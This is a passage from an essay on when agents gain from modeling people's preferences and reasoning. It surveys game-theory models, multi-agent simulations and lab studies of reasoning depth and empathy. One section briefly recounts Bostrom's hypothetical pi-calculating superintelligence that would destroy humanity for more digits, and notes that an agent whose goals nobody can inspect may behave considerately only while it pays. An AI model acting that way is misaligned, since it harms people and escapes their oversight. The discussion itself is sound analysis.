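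Robalino and Robson (2014), in *The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication*, work out when this kind of knowledge gives an advantage. They mention that a vervet monkey losing a fight sometimes gives the alarm call for a leopard, which makes everybody scatter. The monkey may understand that the others fear leopards, or it may have once given the call by accident and repeated it because it worked. If the monkey never needs another trick, it makes no practical difference which explanation is true.

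In the simplest version of their model, one player chooses left or right, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes. The first player knows her own payoff from each outcome, but not how the second player ranks them. Each game uses four outcomes drawn from a common pool, and new outcomes join the pool over time. Naive players treat each game as a separate problem. They may play perfectly in a game they have seen before, but in a new one they can go only by their own payoffs. Sophisticated players notice which of two outcomes the second player picks and use this in every other game with the same pair.

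A pool of 100 outcomes allows 100 million possible games but contains only 4,950 pairs of outcomes to learn about. Adding one outcome creates 100 new pairs and about 4 million new games. Sophisticated players can keep up with changes that leave naive players facing unfamiliar games nearly all the time.

In Robalino and Robson's model, new outcomes join a pool over time, and the number of games played before each one arrives grows as the size of the pool raised to a power α. They prove that if α is between 1 and 3, a strategy of learning others' preferences and choosing the best reply eventually takes over the population. With 100 outcomes in the pool, these limits correspond to 100 and 1 million games per new outcome. The upper limit is higher if players have more than two acts to choose from at each turn.

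The result still holds if thinking carries a small enough penalty in each game, but the penalty can reverse it when new outcomes arrive very slowly or too quickly. If they arrive very slowly, naive players have already seen most games and can do well without incurring the penalty to learn anyone's preferences. If they arrive too quickly, sophisticated players can't learn the preferences in time and may incur the penalty for no benefit. A model of people that includes their values is therefore most useful in a world that changes too fast for an agent to memorize situations, but slowly enough for it to learn what people want.

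Values may also take less memory to store. Robalino and Robson point out that naive players have to remember every game, while sophisticated players need to remember only pairs of outcomes. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* similarly argues that one sophisticated strategy that carries over to new interactions can be less complex overall than many strategies that are each simple. This saving is the best reason to expect a capable agent with varied plans to represent what people want, even if it cares only about predicting them.

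Learning preferences is easier in the model than it often is in practice. The model's players always take an option that is clearly best for them, and each belongs to a population so large that nobody gains by hiding a preference. By contrast, a trade union bargaining with a single employer has good reason to hide how long its members are willing to strike. Omohundro expects powerful agents in a fight to behave similarly, each trying to make the other use up resources on predicting it.

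The knowledge that gives players an advantage in the model is also fairly limited. Sophisticated players learn how others rank outcomes, and Robalino and Robson say it doesn't matter whether the players think anything at all, as long as they behave as if they had learned these rankings. An agent could have an accurate list of such rankings and still not know what makes a person's life go well.

### An agent whose goal is what people want

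So far the agent has had its own goal, and people's wants have mattered only when they affected that goal. Stuart Russell, who helped develop the theory of the value of computation, has proposed a different kind of machine. *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (Quanta Magazine, 2020) lists his three principles for it. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior.

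An assistance game is a formal model in which a person and a machine both act and receive the same score, which depends on the person's preferences. Only the person knows those preferences at the start, so as the machine learns what the person wants, it learns what its own score depends on.

This changes which facts are worth learning. The supermarket in the last section gave the residents' wish for quiet nights a weight of 0.2, against 1 for low prices, and never studied it. Now suppose an assistant sets the delivery schedule on the residents' behalf, and quiet nights matter twice as much to them as low prices, so the wish gets a weight of 2. If information costs the same, the assistant should study this wish until the remaining variance is 0.5, whereas the supermarket left it at 4. The research would cost about 2.1 and reduce the expected loss from misjudging the residents by 7.

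An assistant also still has reason to learn about human values as it gains power. If plan A yields 75 after an objection, an agent with its own goal gains nothing from a model of people. But suppose an assistant values each plan by its worth to the people affected, and plan A is worth 100 if it suits them and 20 if it doesn't. A perfect model of those people is then worth 15 to the assistant, even if nobody can object.

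An assistant still has to limit how much it computes. In the original example, it should choose the coarse model over the perfect one, just as a selfish agent should. It doesn't need to know a person's views on capital punishment to book them a train. But some preference is relevant to nearly every choice it makes, such as wanting a window seat or an early night. If it stops learning too soon, the loss falls on the people it serves.

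### Knowledge that somebody has already paid for

One objection to this limit is that it applies too late, because an agent built on a language model starts out knowing much about what people value. Developers train these models to predict enormous quantities of human writing, in which people explain what they want, complain about what they got and judge one another. Barnett had this kind of knowledge in mind when he pointed to GPT-4's sensible answers to moral questions.

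The objection is largely right about the cost of building a human model. Suppose training a language model costs $100 million and the model answers 100 billion questions. Training then costs a tenth of a cent per question, and only part of that pays for knowledge of people, since the model also learns chemistry, grammar and programming. The agent may have paid none of this, and when it makes a decision, it should count only what it still has to spend.

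Training of this kind also gives an agent knowledge that its own goal would never have justified acquiring. The supermarket would not have paid for a study of sleep, but if its planning software runs on a language model, the software already contains a lot of information about how people feel when lorries wake them at four in the morning. We should not expect such systems to be as ignorant of human values as an agent starting from nothing might be.

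Being given a model can reduce an agent's reason to learn more, however. If the agent in the plan example is given the coarse model, perfecting it would still gain only 7.2. Suppose the remaining work costs 9, the difference between the two models' original costs. The agent should then keep the coarse model unless it would use the perfected one for at least two decisions.

Training also doesn't apply this knowledge to a particular case or gather facts that nobody has written down, such as how many people in this town sleep with their windows open. Both take further computation or investigation. An agent that can redesign itself, as Omohundro expects advanced agents to do, would also have to decide whether its knowledge of people is worth the storage and processing. It would probably keep most of it, because storage takes few resources and the knowledge might later help it achieve its own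 goal.

### Cheaper computation

Another objection is that any limit set by the cost of computation will loosen as computation gets cheaper. According to Stanford University's AI Index Report 2025, the price of running a language model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents by October 2024, a drop of more than 280-fold.

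A much smaller drop than this would change the answer in the plan example. If the cost of both human models fell by 20 percent, the perfect model would be as good a choice as the coarse one, and any further drop would make it better. The effect is just as strong when an agent can choose its own level of detail. If the supermarket's price of information fell 280-fold, the optimal remaining variance in its estimate of residents' wish for quiet nights would fall from 4 to about 0.02. It would then know almost exactly how much they wanted quiet, even though this hardly affected its profits.

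This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that the resources needed for computation will keep powerful agents ignorant of people. But reducing those resources doesn't raise the gross value of a human model, so where that value is zero, the agent still has no reason to build one. If plan A yields 75 after people object, the agent would have no reason to predict their reactions even if computation took no resources.

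Cheaper computation also makes the agent's other projects cheaper. If the price of computation falls by half, Omohundro's chess robot can study its opponents more, but it can also search further ahead on the board. How much of the extra computation it should use to study opponents depends on where that computation would most improve its chances of winning.

Some parts of modeling people don't get easier when computation gets cheaper. An interview takes just as long, and people can refuse to give one. Other calculations are so large that a lower price barely helps. With 280 times as much computing power for the same money, an agent could make up for only about eight unknown digits of the safe's secret 40-digit binary combination. If predicting a crowd means following every way that each person's choice might affect everyone else's, the same fall in price might let an agent forecast only slightly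 further ahead.

### What behavior can't reveal

The hardest objection is that no amount of computation may be enough. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether a machine that knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could work out what the person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two parts. A reward function R scores each act in each situation, and a planner p, which includes all the person's mistakes and biases, turns R into behavior. Given the behavior π, the machine has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner produces that behavior from that reward function. The proof is very short, since we can always define a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is.

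Consider a man who buys a lottery ticket every Friday. Here are some ways to explain him:

- He wants to be rich and overestimates his chance of winning.
- He wants to buy lottery tickets, and does it perfectly rationally.
- He wants not to buy lottery tickets, and always does the opposite of what he wants.
- He wants nothing, and buys the tickets mechanically.

If we fill in the details properly, all four explanations make the same predictions about everything he will ever do. Most of us would choose the first. It doesn't help to take the simplest, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The last three explanations can be described with little more than a record of what the man does, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. The first is more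 complicated because it has to specify his particular mistake. For any sensible explanation, there is also another of about the same length in which he wants exactly the opposite and plans exactly backward.

These results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation has the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann claim only that the results hold for reasonable languages, a term with no settled definition. This seems a small weakness, since designing a language to favor the right explanation would require already knowing it.

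Which explanation is true hardly matters to an agent with its own goal. A lottery company needs to know whether the man will buy a ticket on Friday, and whether he would still buy one if the price doubled. All four explanations imply the same answers, so none of the company's possible choices depends on which is true, and the value of finding out is zero.

What an assistant should do depends on which explanation is right. Under the first, it might tell the man his real chance of winning. Under the second, it might buy the tickets for him, and under the third, it should perhaps stop him from buying them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if the machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the maximum possible. More computation doesn't help, because the machine could already predict the man perfectly.

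The machine lacks an assumption about how people's behavior relates to their wants. Robalino and Robson's players can learn preferences because the model includes the assumption that everybody takes an option that is clearly best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and say that observation alone can't supply them. They think people must share many of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

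A theory of how people economize on thinking may not be enough to separate their values from their mistakes. It can explain some mistakes. If a chess player misses a forced win eight moves deep, we can say that he wanted to win but could not search that far. Armstrong and Mindermann consider treating human biases as sensible ways of economizing on computation in the kind of environment where our ancestors lived. They think this would be extremely hard to do in practice. It would also require assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, an assumption they reject.

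Human writing makes the problem easier but doesn't remove it. A language model can predict that most people would call the man's ticket-buying a mistake. But its designers can treat that judgment as evidence about what he wants only if they assume that people are fairly good judges of one another. That assumption seems reasonable, and it may be enough for an assistant.

### Understanding people and caring about them

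Even a perfect model of humans and the right normative assumptions would give an agent no new reason to care about people, because learning changes its probabilities but not its utilities. Suppose plan A yields a utility of 75 after people object to it, and plan B yields 70. An agent that knows exactly how much people will suffer from plan A still prefers it. If plan A yielded only 20 after an objection, the same agent would choose plan B and look considerate without caring any more about people.

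A change in circumstances can therefore change how an agent treats people, even if its understanding stays the same. Bostrom gives the example of a superintelligent agent that wants only to calculate digits of pi. It might be possible to arrange things so that the agent gets the most digits by promoting human welfare, but it would destroy humanity instead once it expected to get more digits that way.

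Changing how much computation it takes to understand people doesn't solve this problem. A better model of people might help an indifferent agent avoid harming them by accident, but it might also help the agent succeed at something harmful that requires knowing people well. Which effect matters more depends on the agent's goal and on what people can still do to it.

Bostrom describes how an agent might come to have a goal that takes other people into account. If possible partners can see its goals, they may refuse to deal with it unless it values keeping its promises as an end in itself, which gives the agent a reason to adopt that goal. But this reason depends on the partners' ability to check, so an agent whose goals nobody can inspect would gain nothing by changing them, however well it understood the people it was dealing with.

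## Simulated agents that pay to model others

The house seller has to predict what the couple will do if she refuses their offer. That depends partly on what they expect her to do next, which depends on what they think she believes about them. She could follow this chain for as long as she likes. The number of steps she works through is her depth of reasoning, and each step takes more computation.

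Computer scientists have studied how far an agent should go in modeling others by building simple agents that play games with one another. This lets them count the models each agent builds and measure how much better it plays.

### A tree of models

In *Recursive Agent Modeling Using Limited Rationality*, Vidal and Durfee (1995) applied a version of Russell and Wefald's formula to this problem. In their test, four predators chase a prey around a square grid. The prey moves at random, all five agents move at once, and no two can occupy the same square. The predators succeed if they surround the prey or pin it against a wall.

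Each of the four predators can work out how good every combination of moves would be for it. A predator has five possible moves and the prey has four, so there are 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 combinations. To choose well, a predator has to predict what the other three will do. It can assume they are equally likely to make any move, or it can model another predator by working out the payoffs of the same 2,500 combinations from that predator's position. But that predator is also predicting three others, so the first may want to model those predictions too.

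The result is a tree with the predator's own payoffs at the top, three models below them, nine below those and 27 below those. These four levels contain 40 models, counting the top one, and a fifth level would bring the total to 121. With ten predators, four levels would require 820 models, each with about 39 million combinations of moves.

Most of these models won't change what the predator does, so Vidal and Durfee let it build them one at a time. They define the gain from building a model as

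G = P(α′, β′) − P(α, β′) − TC

Here α is the move the predator favored before building the model, and α′ is the move it favors afterward. β′ is its updated prediction of what the others will do, P is the payoff, and TC is the time cost, which rises with the size of the model and can rise without limit as a deadline approaches.

The payoffs of the old and new plans are both calculated from the updated prediction, as they were for the agent choosing between plans A and B. Suppose a predator plans to go north and expects a payoff of 10. It then models a second predator and finds that they would collide, so going north is worth only 2, while going east is worth 6. By modeling the other predator, it gained 4, minus the time it took. If it counted the fall from 10 to 6 as a loss, it would learn to avoid modeling agents that might get in its way.

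The predator can't know a model's gain before building it, so it estimates the gain. It looks up what predators in similar positions have usually done and checks whether that prediction would change its own move. It then builds the model with the highest expected gain, and repeats this until no model has an expected gain above zero. This policy is meta-greedy, so it can miss models that are useful only in combination. Vidal and Durfee suggest that setting the threshold slightly below zero would help.

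| How each predator chooses | Models built per move | Average moves to catch the prey |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches the prey and ignores the others | None | 41.97 |
| One-level search | 1 | Never caught it |
| Two-level search | 4 | 23.4 |
| Three-level search | 13 | 22.4 |
| Four-level search | 40 | 17.3 |
| Selective search | 4.2 | 18.5 |

The selective predators caught the prey nearly as fast as those that searched all four levels, and built about a tenth as many models. They were also about five moves faster than the two-level predators, which built almost the same number of models, so an agent's choice of models matters a great deal. The one-level predators, which assumed that the others moved at random, did worse than predators that ignored one another.

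### When the saving pays

Vidal and Durfee estimate the total time for a hunt as

T = t(Nx + 1)

where t is the number of moves, N is the number of models built per move, and x is the time needed to build one model, as a fraction of the time needed to make a move. If we assume that predators that ignore the others spend no time thinking, the totals are as follows.

| x | Ignoring the others | Four-level search | Selective search |
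|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 42.0 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| 0.01 | 42.0 | 24.2 | 19.3 |
| 0.1 | 42.0 | 86.5 | 26.3 |
| 0.5 | 42.0 | 363.3 | 57.4 |

The four-level search is fastest only if x is below about 0.002. The selective search is best from there up to about 0.3, above which the predators would do better to ignore one another. Without selective search, modeling the others to four levels would be worthwhile only up to about 0.036.

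These totals leave out the work of compiling the stored list of strategies that the selective predators used to estimate what a model would show. Vidal and Durfee compiled the list by generating random positions and searching each to three or four levels. It covered about 3,000 groups of similar positions, usually with around five entries each. That is some 15,000 searches of 13 or 40 models each, or between 195,000 and 600,000 models in all. Compared with the four-level search, four selective predators avoid building about 2,500 models per hunt, so it would take between 80 and 240 hunts to recover the computation that went into the list. Spread over thousands of hunts, that computation would add little to each one.

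The list also worked because all four predators used the same payoffs, and a predator's position alone determined what it was thinking. Vidal and Durfee note that this fails for agents with individual biases or different past experiences. An agent dealing with people would need a much larger list, or a good way to judge which people and situations are alike.

### A market with dishonest sellers

In *The Impact of Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1996), Vidal and Durfee simulated a market to find out when agents gain by modeling their customers and competitors. They were helping to design a digital library in which programs would buy and sell services such as web searches, and they expected some programs to take advantage of others. They extended the work in *Learning Nested Agent Models in an Information Economy* (1998).

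The simulated market had five buyers and eight sellers. When a buyer asked for bids, every seller named a price, and the buyer chose one and paid. The buyer learned the quality of the good only after paying. The buyer's payoff was three times the quality minus the price. Each seller's quality was fixed, and higher quality cost more to produce. Vidal and Durfee ran each mix of agents 100 times, with 10,000 auctions per run.

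The simplest agents learned by trial and error which prices worked well and did not model anyone else. One-level agents recorded what each of the others had done and used this to predict what they would do next. Two-level sellers assumed their competitors were one-level agents and worked out what those agents would bid.

Buyers without models could not tell the sellers apart, so sellers of poor goods could charge as much as sellers of good ones, who lost money. One-level buyers remembered what each seller had supplied and soon bought only from the best.

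For a seller, the benefit of modeling depended on how much the price changed. When all the sellers supplied the same quality, the price settled and a one-level seller did no better than the rest, but when quality varied, the price kept changing and the one-level seller won more auctions. Vidal and Durfee measured volatility as the number of price changes between consecutive auctions divided by the number of auctions. Within each of two groups of markets, the one-level seller's share of wins rose linearly with volatility.

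Their explanation is that watching what others do is a quicker way to learn than trying out prices and waiting to see the profits. A slow market leaves enough time to find good prices by either method, but in a fast one only the seller that watches the others can keep up. Similarly, Robalino and Robson found that learning other players' preferences is most useful when new situations keep arising.

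A seller could in principle measure volatility to decide whether modeling is worth the effort, but it would first need to know something about how the other agents reason, because the slope of the line depends on their reasoning.

Modeling could also reduce a seller's profits. When the buyers were one-level agents, a one-level seller earned less than an identical seller without models. The one-level seller wrongly assumed that the buyers could not recognize quality, so it charged too much, and they bought from its cheaper competitor. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns what an agent can expect by its own probabilities. By its own probabilities, the seller did expect to gain from its model.

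Competition among modelers also reduced the benefit of modeling. As more sellers became one-level agents, each earned less, and once there were more than four, a similar seller without models earned more than they did. A lone two-level seller won the vast majority of auctions against one-level sellers, even when some of them offered slightly better goods, but Vidal and Durfee had given it perfect models of every other agent.

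Unlike the predators, these agents faced no penalty for computation. The market results therefore show the value of modeling before any deduction for computation, and that value was sometimes zero or negative. Vidal and Durfee expected agents to settle eventually at the depth where the gains from modeling balance the computation it requires, but they did not work out what that depth would be.

### Negotiating with people

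In *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, Ficici and Pfeffer (2008) describe experiments in which the other players were real people. In the game they used, Colored Trails, players move across a board of colored squares and hand in a chip of the right color for each step. A player scores 100 points for reaching the goal and 10 for each unused chip, and loses 25 for each square she falls short.

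In their version, two proposers each offer to exchange chips with a third player, the responder, who can accept at most one offer. The proposers can see the responder's chips but not each other's. A good proposer should therefore think about what the responder needs and what the rival might offer.

Ficici and Pfeffer recorded 268 games among people and fitted models of how proposers choose. In the simplest model, the proposer considers only the benefits an offer would bring the two players exchanging chips. In successively richer models, the proposer also predicts what the responder will do, then what the rival will do, and then what the rival thinks the proposer will do. Ficici and Pfeffer tested the models on 108 decisions they had not used for fitting.

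They also built programs to play as proposers against 59 more people. Some programs copied people by making the offer that a model rated most likely for a human. Others used the model to predict the rival, then made the offer with the highest expected score for themselves. The points below are total gains over 45 starting positions.

| What the model assumes a proposer predicts | Probability given to the actual offer | Points from copying | Points from exploiting |
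|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5.0% | 574 | 1,427 |
| The responder | 5.8% | 1,325 | 1,575 |
| The responder and the rival | 6.4% | 1,739 | 1,531 |
| Also what the rival predicts | 6.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

I calculated the probabilities, which are geometric means, from the paper's measure of fit. Random guessing gives 2.4 percent, because a proposer can typically choose from dozens of offers. Modeling the responder and the rival improved the predictions, but the next step added almost nothing. On a second group of people, it raised the probability only from 5.47 to 5.50 percent.

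That last step also required much more computation. To predict the rival, a model has to consider every set of chips the rival might hold and every offer the rival might make with each set, and repeat this at every further level. The richest model took so long to run that Ficici and Pfeffer could not train it and used weights from a simpler model instead. This makes the comparison slightly unfair, but they had started the next-richest model from the same weights, and training did not improve it.

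The best copying program did about as well as the human proposers, who gained 1,693 points. The exploiting programs did worse because their model of the responder predicted that people would accept greedy offers. Copying was safer because it also reproduced people's willingness to leave something for the other side. Responders gained 1,870 points from the best copying program and less than 600 from any exploiting program.

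### He thinks that she thinks

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and use these to predict what they will do. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) tested how much theory of mind is useful in competitive games, including rock–paper–scissors.

A zero-order player in the simulation expects his opponent to repeat herself. If she has mostly played paper, he plays scissors. A first-order player considers what she expects of him. If he has mostly played paper, he expects her to play scissors, so he plays rock. A second-order player considers what she thinks he expects of her. If she has mostly played paper, she may expect him to play scissors and choose rock in response, so he plays paper. The players don't know how deeply their opponents reason, but they gradually come to rely on whichever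 depth has predicted well.

First-order and second-order players clearly beat opponents who reasoned one step less deeply. Third-order players had only a small advantage over second-order ones. Fourth-order players had almost none over third-order ones, and in rock–paper–scissors the faster learner usually won. The pattern was similar in a version with five moves and in a bidding game with several rounds, which suggests that the advantage didn't shrink just because three moves left deeper players with nothing new to predict.

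De Weerd and colleagues explain that a second-order player can't follow what a third-order opponent is doing, so it loses confidence in all its predictions and keeps changing its strategy, which makes it hard to predict. They also found that in simple games, a player gains more by remembering more of its opponent's past moves than by modeling the opponent's mind, but in the bidding game, theory of mind added a benefit beyond memory.

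Returns to modeling others can increase from the first level to the second. In *Negotiating with other minds*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2017) studied bargaining between agents with incomplete information. First-order theory of mind helped only a little, but second-order theory of mind helped greatly, because an agent could then consider how its offers would reveal its own interests. An agent that judges each level separately could therefore stop too early. For example, the agent in *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) stops adding levels when the next one would improve the coherence of its model by less than a fixed threshold, so it may never reach the second level if the first adds little.

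How much an agent gains from modeling others also depends on how well it could do from experience alone. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) used a game much like Ficici and Pfeffer's, with simulated players that had played 1,000 practice games. When the board, chips and goals stayed the same, a zero-order proposer facing a zero-order rival gained about 15 points from negotiating, and a first-order proposer gained 16.8. When all three changed between games, the zero-order proposer gained nothing and the first-order proposer gained 22.

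However, this exaggerates the advantage of theory of mind. There are 5²⁵ possible boards, and the zero-order proposer treated each as new, so he still expected the responder to give him all her chips for nothing. A program that could generalize from one board to a similar one would have learned better without modeling anyone's mind.

When two proposers both modeled each other, most of the benefit went to the responder. On the unchanging board, replacing two zero-order proposers with two second-order ones slightly reduced each proposer's gain, from 15.0 to 14.4 points. The responder's gain rose from 21.4 to 28.1 because each proposer expected the other to make a better offer and tried to match it. A proposer could still lose out if it alone didn't model the other, so both may have to spend computation that leaves neither better off.

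### What games can show about human values

These simulations are useful for refuting general claims. One overconfident seller, even in an artificial market, shows that a more detailed model of others can do harm even when the extra computation carries no penalty. The simulations are much weaker evidence about how often this happens. In the 2013 study, de Weerd and colleagues set out to show that higher-order theory of mind is an advantage in some fairly natural settings, so their games are not a random sample of the situations an agent might face.

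The designers also decide how much is at stake and, in the pursuit game, how long thinking takes. Whether the predators should model one another depends on x, and we can't learn from a simulation what x is for a company deciding how carefully to study its customers.

A bigger difficulty is that the simulated agents mostly knew what the others wanted. Every predator had the same payoffs, and every rock–paper–scissors player wanted to win. The designers supplied these goals, and the agents had to predict how others would pursue them. An agent that models human values also has to learn what people's goals are, and those include far more than winning points or chips.

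For this reason, diminishing returns to depth do not imply diminishing returns to learning what people value. The house seller may have no use for a fourth step of "she thinks that I think", but still have a lot to learn about what the couple want from a house. The exploiting programs in Ficici and Pfeffer's experiment scored higher when they assumed that the rival was predicting the responder than when they assumed that the rival was predicting nobody. A further step of reasoning about the rival did not raise their scores, and they still expected people to accept greedy offers. They would probably have done better to use that computation on a more accurate model of the responder.

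## Laboratory studies of how far people reason about others

Modeling other people takes mental effort, which is much harder to measure than a program's computing time. Economists and psychologists try to infer that effort from what people choose, how long they take and which tasks they avoid.

### A game with ten numbers

In one game, two players each choose a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player whose number is exactly one below the other's gets 20 extra tokens. If the numbers are the same, each gets 10 extra. The economists Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein devised the original version, which had no reward for a tie.

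A player who ignores her opponent chooses 20. After one step of reasoning, she sees that he may do the same, so she should choose 19 and collect 39 tokens. After a second step, she sees that he may have thought of this too, so she should choose 18. The reasoning stops at 11, because the best reply to 11 is also 11.

Working through more steps helps her only if she also judges correctly how many steps he will work through. If he chooses 20, she gets 39 tokens by choosing 19 but only 16 by choosing 16.

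Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, model how far such a player thinks. Her kth step of reasoning has a value v(k), which depends on the payoffs, and a mental cost c(k), which depends on her ability and the difficulty of the game. She stops when the next step's cost exceeds its value. As under a meta-greedy policy, she looks only one step ahead, so she may stop before a hard third step even if the fourth would be easy. A player who gets far enough to notice the pattern may find every later step effortless and reason all the way to 11.

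Her choice also depends on what she expects of her opponent. She acts one step deeper than she thinks he will, unless that is beyond her own depth:

steps she acts on = min(her own depth, the depth she expects of him + 1)

Suppose a player can work through four steps of reasoning. If she expects her opponent to take only one, she uses two and chooses 18. If she expects him to take five, she uses all four and chooses 16. We therefore can't tell from an 18 whether she couldn't reason further or saw no need to.

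The value of a step of reasoning in this model differs from the value of a computation as Russell and Wefald defined it. It doesn't depend on the opponent, so a player who is certain that her opponent will choose 20 may still take a third step, although it can't affect her choice. Alaoui and Penta accept that she might stop earlier in such a case, and say their model could easily accommodate this. When they need an exact formula, they also use the largest gain a better choice could bring, not the average gain, so a step that will almost certainly be useless can have a high value. They assume only that players choose as if they calculated these values.

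### Raising the bonus

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates in Barcelona. Half the students knew one another only as "math and sciences" or "humanities". The other half took a test of logic puzzles and learned whether their own score was "high" or "low". In the analysis, the science group includes the high scorers and the humanities group includes the low scorers.

Each student played against a member of their own group, a member of the other group, and a number that a member of the other group had chosen when playing within that group. The third version tests whether students think about what their opponent expects, since a humanities student may choose differently when facing a scientist. The bonus for choosing a number exactly one below the opponent's was either 20 or 80 tokens, each worth five euro cents. Students didn't see their results until the end, so they couldn't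 learn from experience. Their average choices were as follows.

| Opponent | Science group, bonus 20 | Science group, bonus 80 | Humanities group, bonus 20 | Humanities group, bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.2 |
| Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 16.0 |
| Other group playing among themselves | 17.9 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 16.0 |

Quadrupling the bonus lowered the average choice in every case, by between half a step and just over one step. Of the students who changed their number, roughly 80 percent changed it in the direction the model predicts.

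The evidence that choices depend on the opponent is weaker. With the small bonus, the science group chose numbers about 0.4 lower against one another than against the humanities group, and about 0.6 lower than against humanities students who had been playing among themselves. The first difference could fairly easily be due to chance. The humanities group chose much the same numbers whoever they played. With the large bonus, the predicted differences disappeared in both groups. Alaoui and Penta suggest that the science students thought humanities students would reason just as well if they had enough reason to try. This is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

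Nearly all the students would have done worse by following the full chain of reasoning. When the science group played among themselves for the small bonus, choosing 18 would have earned about 25 tokens on average, and choosing 11 fewer than 12. The best choice was 17 or 18 in every version, so to choose well, a player needed to know that other people usually stop reasoning after a step or two.

### How long people take

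If people reason in steps, choices that require more steps should take longer. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier (2020), in *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, timed 128 students in Cologne to test this.

The students played several versions of the game with ten numbers, and then a guessing game in which 32 people each choose a number from 0 to 100 and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50, so the best choice is 33. If the others also work this out, the best choice is 22, and if they work that out too, it is 15, and so on. Each further step was associated with about 4.5 to 5 seconds of extra thought. This pattern appeared mainly among students who did well on a separate test of careful thinking. Among the rest, there was no clear relation between time and steps, perhaps because some had picked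 a low number at random.

The game with ten numbers gave less clear results. The students saw a row of ten boxes and earned the bonus by choosing the box just to the left of their opponent's. In the standard version, the amounts in the boxes fell steadily from right to left. In the flat version, the rightmost box contained 20 points and all the others contained the same smaller amount. Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier compared a bonus of 20 points with one of 40.

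| Version | Average steps, bonus 20 | Average steps, bonus 40 | Change in time with the larger bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.51 | 1.71 | 2.4 seconds shorter |
| Flat | 1.46 | 1.58 | 1.9 seconds longer |

Students took about ten seconds on average in both versions, so these are large changes. The simplest form of the theory predicts that a larger bonus leads to more steps and therefore more time, but in the standard version students appeared to take more steps in less time.

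Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier explain this by the well-established finding that people decide faster when one option is clearly better. A larger bonus could then make each step quicker while also leading people to take more steps. Total time could therefore rise or fall, so neither result in the table counts against the explanation. The explanation does predict that each step should take less time when the bonus is larger. In the standard version, the larger bonus reduced the extra time per step by about a second, but the reduction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no such effect in the flat version.

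In a third version, the amounts instead rose with distance from the 20, so the box one step away contained the least and the box nine steps away contained almost as much as the 20. Between a quarter and a third of students chose one of the two furthest boxes, which on the usual interpretation would mean that they had reasoned eight or nine steps deep. Among the students who didn't take the 20, there was no sign that these choices took longer than those requiring fewer steps. The students who chose the furthest boxes had probably just taken the largest amount that still gave them a chance of the bonus, in which case their choices alone would greatly overstate how far they had reasoned about others.

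### Avoiding other people's feelings

The number games test whether people predict a stranger's next move, but a model of what people value also has to include how they feel. *Empathy Is Hard Work*, by Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues, examined whether people try to avoid working out how others feel.

In the empathy selection task, participants repeatedly choose between two decks of cards and then see a photograph of a person. Depending on the deck, they are instructed either to share that person's feelings and describe them or, usually, to describe something external, such as the person's age and gender. In most of the studies, a timer made each response take at least ten seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by choosing the easier deck.

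In 11 online studies, 1,204 people chose the empathy deck 35.5 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected if they had no preference. The rate ranged from 22 to 41 percent across studies. Participants rated empathy as more effortful and more unpleasant than the alternative, and thought they were worse at it. They also chose it less as the task went on.

Participants avoided empathizing with happy faces about as much as with angry or sad ones, which counts against the explanation that people don't want to share a stranger's distress. They might also have avoided empathy because they dislike putting feelings into words, so in two of the studies they only had to say whether a picture would make somebody feel good or bad. They could choose whether to judge their own reaction or another person's, and chose the other person's 30 percent of the time in one study and 34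 percent in the other. These two studies are the most relevant here because they concern predicting someone's reaction as well as sharing a feeling.

Cameron and colleagues also tried to change how hard empathy seemed. In two studies, participants who were told they were better at empathy than 95 percent of people chose the empathy deck 48 and 51 percent of the time, while those who were told they were average chose it 22 and 33 percent of the time. These results support the idea that people avoid empathy because it seems hard. But the first group was also told they were average at the other task, and the second group that they were excellent at it, so participants may just have preferred the task they had been praised for.

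The task leaves out the value of understanding people. Participants gained nothing by being right about a stranger in a photograph, so even slight effort was a reason to choose the other deck. When Cameron and colleagues offered imaginary payments, participants wanted about 39 cents more to choose empathy. A house seller with $5,000 at stake would presumably make the effort. People may also find empathy easier with those they know. Neuroscience News' *People Often Avoid Feeling Compassion for Others* describes a follow-up in which people also tended to avoid compassion, and quotes Daryl Cameron suggesting that compassion for one's family may feel easier.

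### Leaving things out of a plan

People can also save effort by simplifying their picture of a problem before reasoning about it. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, Ho and colleagues (2022) asked people to navigate on-screen mazes and then report how aware they had been of each obstacle.

Ho and colleagues score a simplified map of the maze by how good a route it leads to, minus a penalty for each obstacle it includes. A good map leaves out an obstacle in a far corner but includes one that blocks the obvious route. People reported being more aware of the obstacles that a good map would include. The supermarket applied the same principle when it studied how much residents cared about prices and ignored their wish for quiet nights.

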